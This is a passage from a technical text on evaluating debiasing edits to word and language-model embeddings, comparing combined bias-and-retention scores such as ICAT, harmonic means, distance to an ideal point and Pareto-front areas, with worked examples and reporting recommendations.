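Here v is a word's vector before the edit, v′ is its vector afterwards, and N is the number of words. If eight of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same after the edit, its stability is 0.8.

The researchers took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" in GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings and used principal component analysis to find the main directions among them. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. They then removed these directions from the embeddings one at a time, starting with the first.

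Removing the first direction cut direct bias almost to zero, and removing more had little further effect on it. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Each extra direction also changed the embedding further, with displacement growing and neighbour stability declining overall. This fits the results for INLP, which removes up to 35 directions and lost the most on SIRT's fraction scores for GloVe.

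Part of this pattern is mathematically certain because the directions are at right angles, so each further removal can only move a vector further from its original position. If a vector has a component of 0.3 along the first direction and 0.4 along the second, removing the first moves it by 0.3, and removing both moves it by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The decline in neighbour stability is therefore more informative. Kresin and colleagues plot only normalised curves, so we can't tell how many neighbours a typical word lost.

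Neither measure distinguishes lost information from successful debiasing. If "receptionist" drops out of the nearest neighbours of "nurse", stability falls, although Gonen and Goldberg would count this as less remaining bias. "Matriarch" could keep nine of its ten neighbours and still lose useful gender information by ending up as close to "man" as to "woman". Displacement can also be large when nothing is lost. Reversing the sign of every number in an embedding moves each vector of length 1 by a distance of 2 but leaves all the cosines unchanged.

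These measures are most useful for words that have nothing to do with gender, such as "Tuesday" or "copper". Removing gender bias should not change their neighbours, so any change is a side effect.

### Building a retention test from a keep list

A keep list, which records the gender associations that an edit should preserve for a particular use, can supply the test items that general benchmarks lack. For a system that predicts disease, some of them might be:

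| What the item tests | Test | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Matriarch" is female | Does "The matriarch saw a doctor" entail "The woman saw a doctor"? | Yes |
| "Nurse" is not female by definition | Does "The nurse saw a doctor" entail "The woman saw a doctor"? | No, it is neutral |
| Meaning unrelated to gender | Does "The matriarch saw a doctor" entail "Somebody saw a doctor"? | Yes |
| Breast cancer mostly affects women | Predict the share of women among patients from the vector | At least 99% |
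| Fibromyalgia affects women slightly more often | The same | 56%, as among Maccabi's patients |

The "nurse" item would detect a model that keeps both facts and stereotypes. The "somebody" item tests for general damage, because a model that fails it has lost information other than gender.

1. **Write the items before editing anything.** Give each fact its source and year. Include rare words as well as common ones, and use several sentence patterns, with some sentences from the text that the system will actually process.

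2. **Keep the test words out of the edit.** They should not help define the gender direction, appear on a list of protected words or train the method in any other way. Limisiewicz and colleagues, for example, used factual prompts to locate the information they wanted to preserve, so a fair test of their method needs different ones.

3. **Test the vectors the way the system will use them.** If the system will stay unchanged, run the items through it as it is. If somebody will retrain it, retrain it for the test too. For the disease items, train a small regression model on the vectors and patient figures for half of the diseases, then predict the share of women for the other half.

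4. **Run the unedited embedding and a control.** The unedited embedding shows which items the system could answer in the first place. For a control, remove a random direction instead of the gender direction, which shows how much the scores change for reasons unrelated to gender.

5. **Score definitional items against guessing.** The share of the original advantage that an edit kept is

 (edited score − guessing score) / (unedited score − guessing score)

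 Random guessing among three answers gives 33.3%. On GloVe contradictions, INLP therefore kept (63.4 − 33.3)/(88.8 − 33.3), or 54%, and OSCaR kept 77%.

6. **Score statistical items against the facts.** Women were 92% of the participants in fibromyalgia trials, so an unedited medical embedding might predict a share of 90%. If the edited one predicts 60%, a comparison with the original would record a large loss, but the error has shrunk from 34 percentage points to 4.

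7. **Average over words, not sentences.** Calculate a score for each word, average those scores, and estimate the margin of error by resampling the words. A thousand sentences about one matriarch are still evidence about one word. Look at the lowest scores separately, because a good average can hide the one diagnosis that the edit erased.

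## Reporting bias and retained information together

An edit that removes more bias often removes more useful information too. Suppose one edit removes 60% of the measured bias and keeps 70% of the useful information, while another removes 40% and keeps 90%. Neither is better on both measures, so choosing between them means deciding how much lost information a given reduction in bias is worth. Anyone who combines the two measurements into one score makes that decision for the reader, often without saying so.

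### ICAT

ICAT, StereoSet's combined score, multiplies the language modelling score (LMS) by a penalty that depends on how far the stereotype score (SS) is from its ideal of 50. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72, and so does a model with an LMS of 72 and an SS of 50. The second model has no overall preference for stereotypes, but it ranks an unrelated continuation above a meaningful one 28% of the time.

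*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) bases the formula on three requirements. A perfect model should score 100, a model that always prefers stereotypes (or always prefers their opposites) should score 0, and a model that answers at random should score 50. Other formulas also meet these requirements. Squaring the stereotype penalty, for example, leaves all three scores unchanged, but the first model above then scores 90 × (40/50)² = 57.6 while the second still scores 72. The requirements therefore don't determine how much a moderate bias should lower the score.

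Near-ties also occur between real models. XLNet-large scored 72.0, with an LMS of 78.2 and an SS of 54.0. BERT-base scored 71.2, with an LMS of 85.4 and an SS of 58.3. Their combined scores are less than a point apart, even though XLNet-large is clearly less stereotyped and BERT-base better at language modeling.

A bigger problem with using ICAT to measure edited embeddings is that the LMS hardly depends on true gender information. In one StereoSet item, a model must complete "Girls tend to be more _ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". A model that no longer links "matriarch" to "woman" can still reject "fish", so it loses no points on this item.

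Averaging can also hide bias. The SS is an average over terms such as "mother" and "grandfather", so a model that rates the stereotype as more likely 80% of the time for one term and 20% for another gets a perfect 50. The ideal of 50 assumes that a stereotype and its opposite should always be equally likely, which Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. In one of their items, a chef makes either "delicious" or "disgusting" food, and a good model should rate "delicious" as more likely.

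### Harmonic and geometric means

A second approach first expresses each measurement as a share of its value in the unedited embedding. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* does this for Spanish and French, where every noun has a grammatical gender. The Spanish word for the moon, "luna", is feminine, but the moon is not female. The aim is to remove this kind of gender from words for things while keeping the difference between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). The two shares are:

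R = 1 − (gap between masculine and feminine nouns after the edit) / (same gap before)

P = (gap between paired occupation words after the edit) / (same gap before)

R is the share of unwanted gender removed, and P is the share of wanted gender kept. The paper combines them in two ways:

Geometric mean = √(R × P)

Harmonic mean = 2RP/(R + P)

If an edit removes 90% of the unwanted gap but keeps only 10% of the wanted one, the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The researchers chose the harmonic mean as their main score because it penalises such imbalances most. It also gives 0 both to an unedited embedding, which removes none of the unwanted gap, and to one whose vectors are all zero, which keeps none of the wanted gap. An ordinary average would give each of them 0.5.

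The paper used the score to compare ways of finding the direction to remove. Subtracting the average feminine noun from the average masculine one worked best, with R = 0.93, P = 0.82 and a harmonic mean of 0.87. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates the two classes, kept slightly more of the wanted gender (0.87) but removed only 0.44 of the unwanted gender, for a harmonic mean of 0.58. (These are averages over many settings, so the formula doesn't reproduce them exactly.)

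Edits with very different results can have nearly the same harmonic mean. With the French model CamemBERT, one version removed 98.9% of the bias and kept 78.4% of the useful information, for a harmonic mean of 0.875. Another removed 90.0% and kept 85.1%, for a harmonic mean of 0.874.

The formula also has no upper limit on P. An edit with R = 0.5 and P = 1 scores 0.67. If it exaggerated the difference between "actor" and "actriz" by half, P would be 1.5 and the score would rise to 0.75. Capping P at 1 and reporting exaggeration separately avoids this. Shares also don't show absolute amounts. Removing 90% of a gap of 0.8 leaves 0.08, while removing half of a gap of 0.1 leaves only 0.05.

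The paper is inconsistent about which direction it used to measure the gaps. In one place it describes measuring them along the direction that the edit removes. Every edited vector has a component of zero along that direction, so R would always be 1 and P always 0. Elsewhere it refers to a separate "semantic gender direction", which fits the published scores better. Anyone who publishes a combined score should state which direction they used for each part.

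### Distance to the optimum

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, treat each edited model as a point on a graph of performance against fairness and measure how far it lies from an ideal point:

Distance = √((1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²)

A smaller distance is better. If one model beats another on both measures, it always has the smaller distance.

They applied this to *Bias in Bios*, the dataset of biographies labelled with 28 professions, using four groups defined by gender and by whether the person's home country is wealthy. They measured performance as accuracy at predicting professions and based fairness on true-positive-rate gaps, with 100% meaning no gap. They compared INLP, the repeated projection method, with three kinds of adversarial training, in which a model learns to predict professions while making the person's group hard for a second network, the adversary,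 to predict. ADV is the basic version, DADV uses several adversaries and pushes them to rely on different features, and A-ADV gives the adversary the person's profession as an input.

For each method, the table shows the setting that came closest to the ideal on validation data. The last column gives the distance recalculated with an ideal accuracy of 82%, roughly what the model achieved without debiasing.

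| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Distance, ideal accuracy 100% | Distance, ideal accuracy 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 81.4% | 62.4% | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| ADV | 64.6% | 83.7% | 39.0 | **23.8** |
| DADV | 68.1% | 79.5% | 37.9 | 24.8 |
| A-ADV | 69.7% | 78.8% | **36.9** | 24.5 |

For ADV, the first distance is √(35.4² + 16.3²) = 39.0 and the second is √(17.4² + 16.3²) = 23.8. A-ADV wins if the ideal is perfect accuracy, but ADV wins if it is the original model's accuracy. Han and colleagues point out that more accurate methods rank better when the ideal accuracy is higher. Neither lead is reliable, because A-ADV's fairness had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across runs.

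The winner also depends on how researchers choose each method's setting, such as the number of projections in INLP. Han and colleagues tried seven rules and calculated the distance to perfect accuracy and fairness each time:

| Rule for choosing the setting | Best method | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | A-ADV | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | INLP | 41.9 |
| Highest fairness | DADV | 39.9 |
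| Highest fairness, losing at most 5 points of accuracy | DADV | 40.4 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | ADV | 41.2 |
| Highest accuracy, gaining at least 5 points of fairness | A-ADV | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy, gaining at least 10 points of fairness | A-ADV | 39.0 |

Every method ranks first at least once. The "highest fairness" rule also shows the danger of ignoring performance, because it selected a version of INLP with 100% fairness and 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up about 30% of the biographies, so this model probably labeled everyone a professor, which makes it useless even though it treats all groups equally.

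### Trade-off curves and the area under them

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how much they remove, so the result from a single setting represents a method poorly. A better comparison plots fairness against accuracy for many settings and keeps only the Pareto-optimal ones. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These points form the Pareto front, which shows the best fairness available at each level of accuracy.

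A user who needs a minimum accuracy or fairness can use the curve to choose a method. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software package that implements 14 debiasing methods, compared INLP with FairSCL, which debiases a model during training. When accuracy had to be at least 0.70, INLP reached a fairness of about 0.95 and FairSCL about 0.89. When fairness had to be at least 0.96, FairSCL reached an accuracy of about 0.53 and INLP about 0.49. The curves cross, so neither method is better in general. Shen and colleagues also tuned settings more systematically than the original papers and got better results, which suggests that some published comparisons partly reflect how much tuning was done.

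To compare whole curves with one number, Han and colleagues calculate the area under the Pareto front. Here is an invented example with two methods:

| Required accuracy | Best fairness, method A | Best fairness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If we treat each row as a rectangle, the area for method A is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.67. For method B it is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.59, so A scores higher. But most of A's advantage comes from accuracies below 0.5, which may be useless in practice. If the system needs an accuracy of at least 0.7, only the last row counts, and B scores higher, 0.07 to 0.06. Han and colleagues propose this kind of partial area for users who know the lowest accuracy or fairness they can accept.

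In their experiment, DADV had the largest full area (0.445), followed by A-ADV (0.440), ADV (0.436) and INLP (0.398). Comparing areas avoids the arbitrary choice of one setting per method, but a difference of 0.005, as between DADV and A-ADV, is little help in choosing a model. The area also weights every part of the curve equally, including the parts nobody would use.

### Choosing the strength of an edit

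Plain projection removes the whole gender component, so it gives one point instead of a curve. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, added a strength setting, θ, to hard debiasing:

w′ = w − θ(w · v)v

Here w is a word's vector, v is the gender direction, and θ is the fraction of the word's gender component to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a word has a gender component of 0.4, a θ of 0.7 leaves 0.12.

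They tested this on Japanese word vectors, using nouns from five topics. For each edited vector, they found the nearest word in the unedited embedding and checked whether a classifier still assigned it to the right topic. They measured bias as the difference between the words' similarity to male terms and to female terms. They then varied θ for one topic at a time.

For politics, the Pareto-optimal strengths (θ) were 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Accuracy barely changed between 0.1 and 0.7, and 0.6 removed more bias than 0.3, so there was no reason to stop at 0.3. Weighting accuracy and bias equally gave a θ of 0.7 for politics and business, 0.8 for science, and 0.9 for sports and entertainment.

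Topic accuracy was 94.9% before the edit, 85.5% after full removal and 93.3% with the tuned strengths. The tuned edit avoided most of the loss while removing 70% to 90% of the gender component. However, Sugino and Itoh chose the strengths using the same task they used to score them, so the result on new words could be worse. Their test is also insensitive to small changes, because an edited vector counts as unchanged until it lies closer to some other word. Topic accuracy measures general meaning, so a separate test would be needed to show whether true gender associations survived.

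Partial removal also offers little protection if someone trains a new classifier on the vectors. If every word keeps 30% of its gender component, a linear classifier can recover the original signal by multiplying its weight for that component by 3.3. Partial removal makes more sense when the system compares vectors directly, as a search engine does.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same units

Accuracy and bias scores have different units, which is why the previous methods need weights or an ideal point. Holstege and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring stereotypes and facts with one regression. For prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", they related the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word to each profession's stereotype score (high for "plumber") and factual score (high for "waiter"):

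log(probability of "he" / probability of "she") = β_s × stereotype score + β_f × factual score + constant

Each additional point on the stereotype or factual scale multiplies the odds of "he" by e^β_s or e^β_f, respectively. The goal is to bring the stereotype multiplier to 1, which means no effect, without changing the factual multiplier.

The table compares LEACE with SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance with the factual score, and with SAL, a related projection without LEACE's whitening step. The stereotype multiplier comes first in each cell.

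| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

If the odds start even, a multiplier of 3.59 raises the probability of "he" to 3.59/4.59, or 78%. After SPLICE, the multiplier is 0.79 and the probability is 44%. All three edits slightly overshoot, so a male stereotype now makes "she" a little more likely.

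Multipliers are easier to compare as logarithms, because doubling and halving the odds then have effects of equal size. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE kept log(7.68)/log(19.02) = 69% of the factual effect and SPLICE kept 88%. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the effect to 116% and 117% of the original, which a report should describe as exaggeration, not extra retention. The exaggeration matters less than it appears from the multipliers, because starting from even odds, an increase in the multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27 raises the probability of "he" only from 94% to 96%.

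SPLICE looks best here because it kept much more factual gender information than the other edits and removed nearly as much stereotyping. In a second test, where models had to work out which profession a pronoun referred to, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other edits in only two of the three models.

The regression needs a list of words that people have already scored, and it covers only "he" and "she". One point on the stereotype scale may not be the same size as one point on the factual scale, so we can't conclude from 15.71 and 3.59 that facts matter more than stereotypes. We can still compare each multiplier before and after an edit.

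### A formula for partial removal in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in one vector space, so that a caption lies close to a matching picture. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (2026), Lian, Hu and colleagues derived a formula for how much of an attribute to remove from each vector. They found the gender direction by comparing prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor".

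Every vector has length 1. Let a be the length of its gender component and b = √(1 − a²) the length of the rest. The edit shrinks the gender component to α and stretches the rest so that the total length is still 1. The two quantities to minimise are:

Leakage: L(α) = α

Utility loss: V(α) = 1 − αa − √(1 − α²) × b

Utility loss is 1 minus the cosine between the edited vector and the original. If the gender component has length 0.3, b is 0.954:

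| Gender component left | Share removed | Utility loss | Share of the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.0119 | 26% |
| 0.116 | 61% | 0.0178 | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.0461 | 100% |

Halving the gender component causes only about a quarter of the utility loss that removing it entirely would. It rotates the vector about half as far, and for small angles the loss grows with the square of the angle.

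The third row is the formula's recommended edit, which leaves 39% of the gender component and causes 39% of the full utility loss. The paper describes this solution as protecting against the worst choice of weights. You get the recommended value only if you first divide each loss by its maximum. The problem printed in the paper compares the raw losses instead, and solving it would leave a component of only 0.036. The result therefore depends on how the designer scales the two losses, even though the formula has no adjustable weights.

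Lian and colleagues got promising results when they used the method with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They tested two kinds of prompt. Prompts that named only an occupation should produce equal numbers of women and men, and prompts that also stated a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor", should produce that gender.

| Edit | Gender imbalance with neutral prompts (lower is better) | Correct gender when the prompt states it |
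|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 75.4% |
| Earlier projection method | 39.6 | 53.4% |
| Lian and colleagues | 39.7 | 74.6% |

Both edits reduced imbalance equally, but the new one kept almost all of the model's ability to follow an explicit request. The percentages come from the five prompts with the poorest match between text and image. The earlier method also projected out some of the meaning of words such as "doctor", so the new edit's partial strength may not explain the whole difference.

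The guarantee covers only how close the debiased vector stays to the original. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover performance on a task. Like mean displacement, utility loss can't distinguish lost information from removed bias.

### One set of results, three winners

Dev and colleagues published GloVe results for four edits in enough detail to test a combined score. The score calculated below is the harmonic mean of the share of bias removed and the share of information kept.

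For the sentence tests, bias is the share of neutral pairs that the model gets wrong. The unedited model got 70.4% wrong and INLP got 46.1% wrong, so INLP removed 1 − 46.1/70.4 = 0.345 of the bias. Correct entailments fell from 96.7% to 79.3% and correct contradictions from 88.8% to 63.4%, so INLP retained 0.820 of the entailments and 0.714 of the contradictions, or 0.767 on average. The harmonic mean of bias removed and information retained is 2 × 0.345 × 0.767/(0.345 + 0.767) = 0.48.

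For the word tests, the WEAT score for occupations measures bias, and the WEAT* score measures retained information. Hard debiasing reduced the WEAT score from 1.768 to 0.241, removing 86.4% of it. With gendered words such as "uncle" and "aunt", it lowered the WEAT* score from 1.856 to 1.554, keeping 83.7%, so the harmonic mean of the two proportions is 0.85. With first names, it lowered the WEAT* score from 1.874 to 0.822, keeping only 43.9%, and the harmonic mean drops to 0.58.

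Each cell gives the share of bias removed, the share of information kept and the harmonic mean:

| Edit | Sentence tests | Word tests, gendered words | Word tests, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | 0.14 / 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.04 / 0.88 / 0.08 | 0.86 / 0.84 / **0.85** | 0.86 / 0.44 / 0.58 |
| INLP | 0.35 / 0.77 / **0.48** | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.47 / 0.57 |
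| OSCaR | 0.17 / 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.82 / **0.84** |

INLP scores best on the sentence tests, hard debiasing on the word tests with gendered words, and OSCaR on the word tests with names. The embeddings and the formula are the same throughout, and the last two columns also use the same bias measurement. Replacing gendered words with names moved hard debiasing from first place to third.

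Hard debiasing's lead over OSCaR with gendered words is weak. It is only 0.04, and the WEAT* scores behind it differ by 0.16, about half the standard deviation that Dev and colleagues found with random words. Some test words also appear in the lists that hard debiasing uses. OSCaR's lead over hard debiasing with names is much larger.

INLP's lead on the sentence tests depends on the formula used to combine bias reduction and retained information. A harmonic mean responds mostly to the smaller score, which here is always bias reduction, so retained information would need about 16 times the weight before OSCaR overtook INLP. With an ordinary weighted average, 1.35 times the weight would be enough. If edits had to keep at least 80% of the information, INLP would be excluded and OSCaR would rank first.

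The lead also doesn't carry over to RoBERTa. The same calculation, with retained information capped at 1, gives 0.56 for OSCaR and 0.30 for INLP.

The intended use should decide which column matters. A system that draws conclusions from sentences should be judged by the sentence tests. Names are harder to judge. A high WEAT* score for names means that the embedding still associates "John" with men and "Amy" with women, which could help a program work out who "she" refers to but is a risk when ranking job applicants. An employer should therefore count that score as remaining bias, and the wrong edits would then score well in the third column.

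### What to publish

A combined score is useful for comparing many settings, but readers also need the separate bias and information measurements so they can apply their own weights or reject an edit that falls below a minimum they care about. They need the results for the unedited embeddings too, because a share of 0.9 means little without the original amount. If the method has a strength setting, they also need the full curve of results across its range.

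Han and colleagues add that the fairness figure summarizes many gaps, so researchers should explain how they calculated it. Suppose the true-positive-rate gaps for three professions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20. Their average is 0.08, their root mean square is 0.12, and their maximum is 0.20. The figure also depends on whether researchers compare rates by difference or by ratio. Rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by 0.05, as do rates of 0.90 and 0.85, but the ratios are 0.5 and 0.94.

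For classifiers, Han and colleagues recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group. Each matrix shows how often the model gave each answer for each true label, and readers can use these counts to calculate most of the common fairness measures. With 28 professions and four groups, there are 4 × 28² = 3,136 counts, which fit in a small file.

The table below is a model report, filled in with the sentence results for OSCaR on GloVe. The intended use is an invented example.

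| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Drawing conclusions from sentences about people at work |
| Associations to remove and keep | Remove links between occupations and gender; keep gender that is part of a word's meaning |
| Embedding and edit | GloVe, trained on 840 billion tokens; OSCaR, with gender defined by "he" and "she" |
| How the system uses the vectors | A new inference model, trained after the edit |
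| Remaining bias | Wrong answers on neutral pairs: 70.4% before, 58.6% after |
| Retained information | Correct entailments: 96.7% before, 91.1% after. Correct contradictions: 88.8% before, 75.9% after |
| General quality | F1 on ordinary sentences: 87.3 before, 86.9 after |
| Retention test words | 12 gendered subjects for entailment, such as "matriarch", and 16 gendered words for contradiction; none of them defined the edit |
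| Results for the worst words | Not published |
| Control edit | Not published for the retention tests |
| Variation between runs | Not published |
| Strength settings tried | One, so there is no curve |
| Combined score | 0.28: harmonic mean, equal weights, shares of the unedited results |

The entries marked "not published" belong in the table because they affect how much a reader should trust the rest.
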